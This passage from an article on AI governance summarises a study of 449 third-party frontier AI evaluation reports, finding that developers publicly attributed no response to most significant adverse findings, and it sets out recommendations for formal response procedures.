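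A published record does little good if the company can ignore the criticism that follows. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence of this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

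Most of these findings didn't require a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company explicitly attributed it to the finding.

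They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures count a company as not having responded if it fixed a problem quietly or announced the fix without mentioning the evaluator, so companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the significant risks. Some may also have had good reasons to disagree with the findings. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases from neglect, which is a problem because the main argument for the present laws is that publicity will keep companies careful.

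Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. A developer could start by adding an eleventh item to its record, listing each significant finding by an outside evaluator, what the company did about it, and the date. If the company did nothing, it would have to explain why. The evaluator could then repeat the test and report whether the problem remained.
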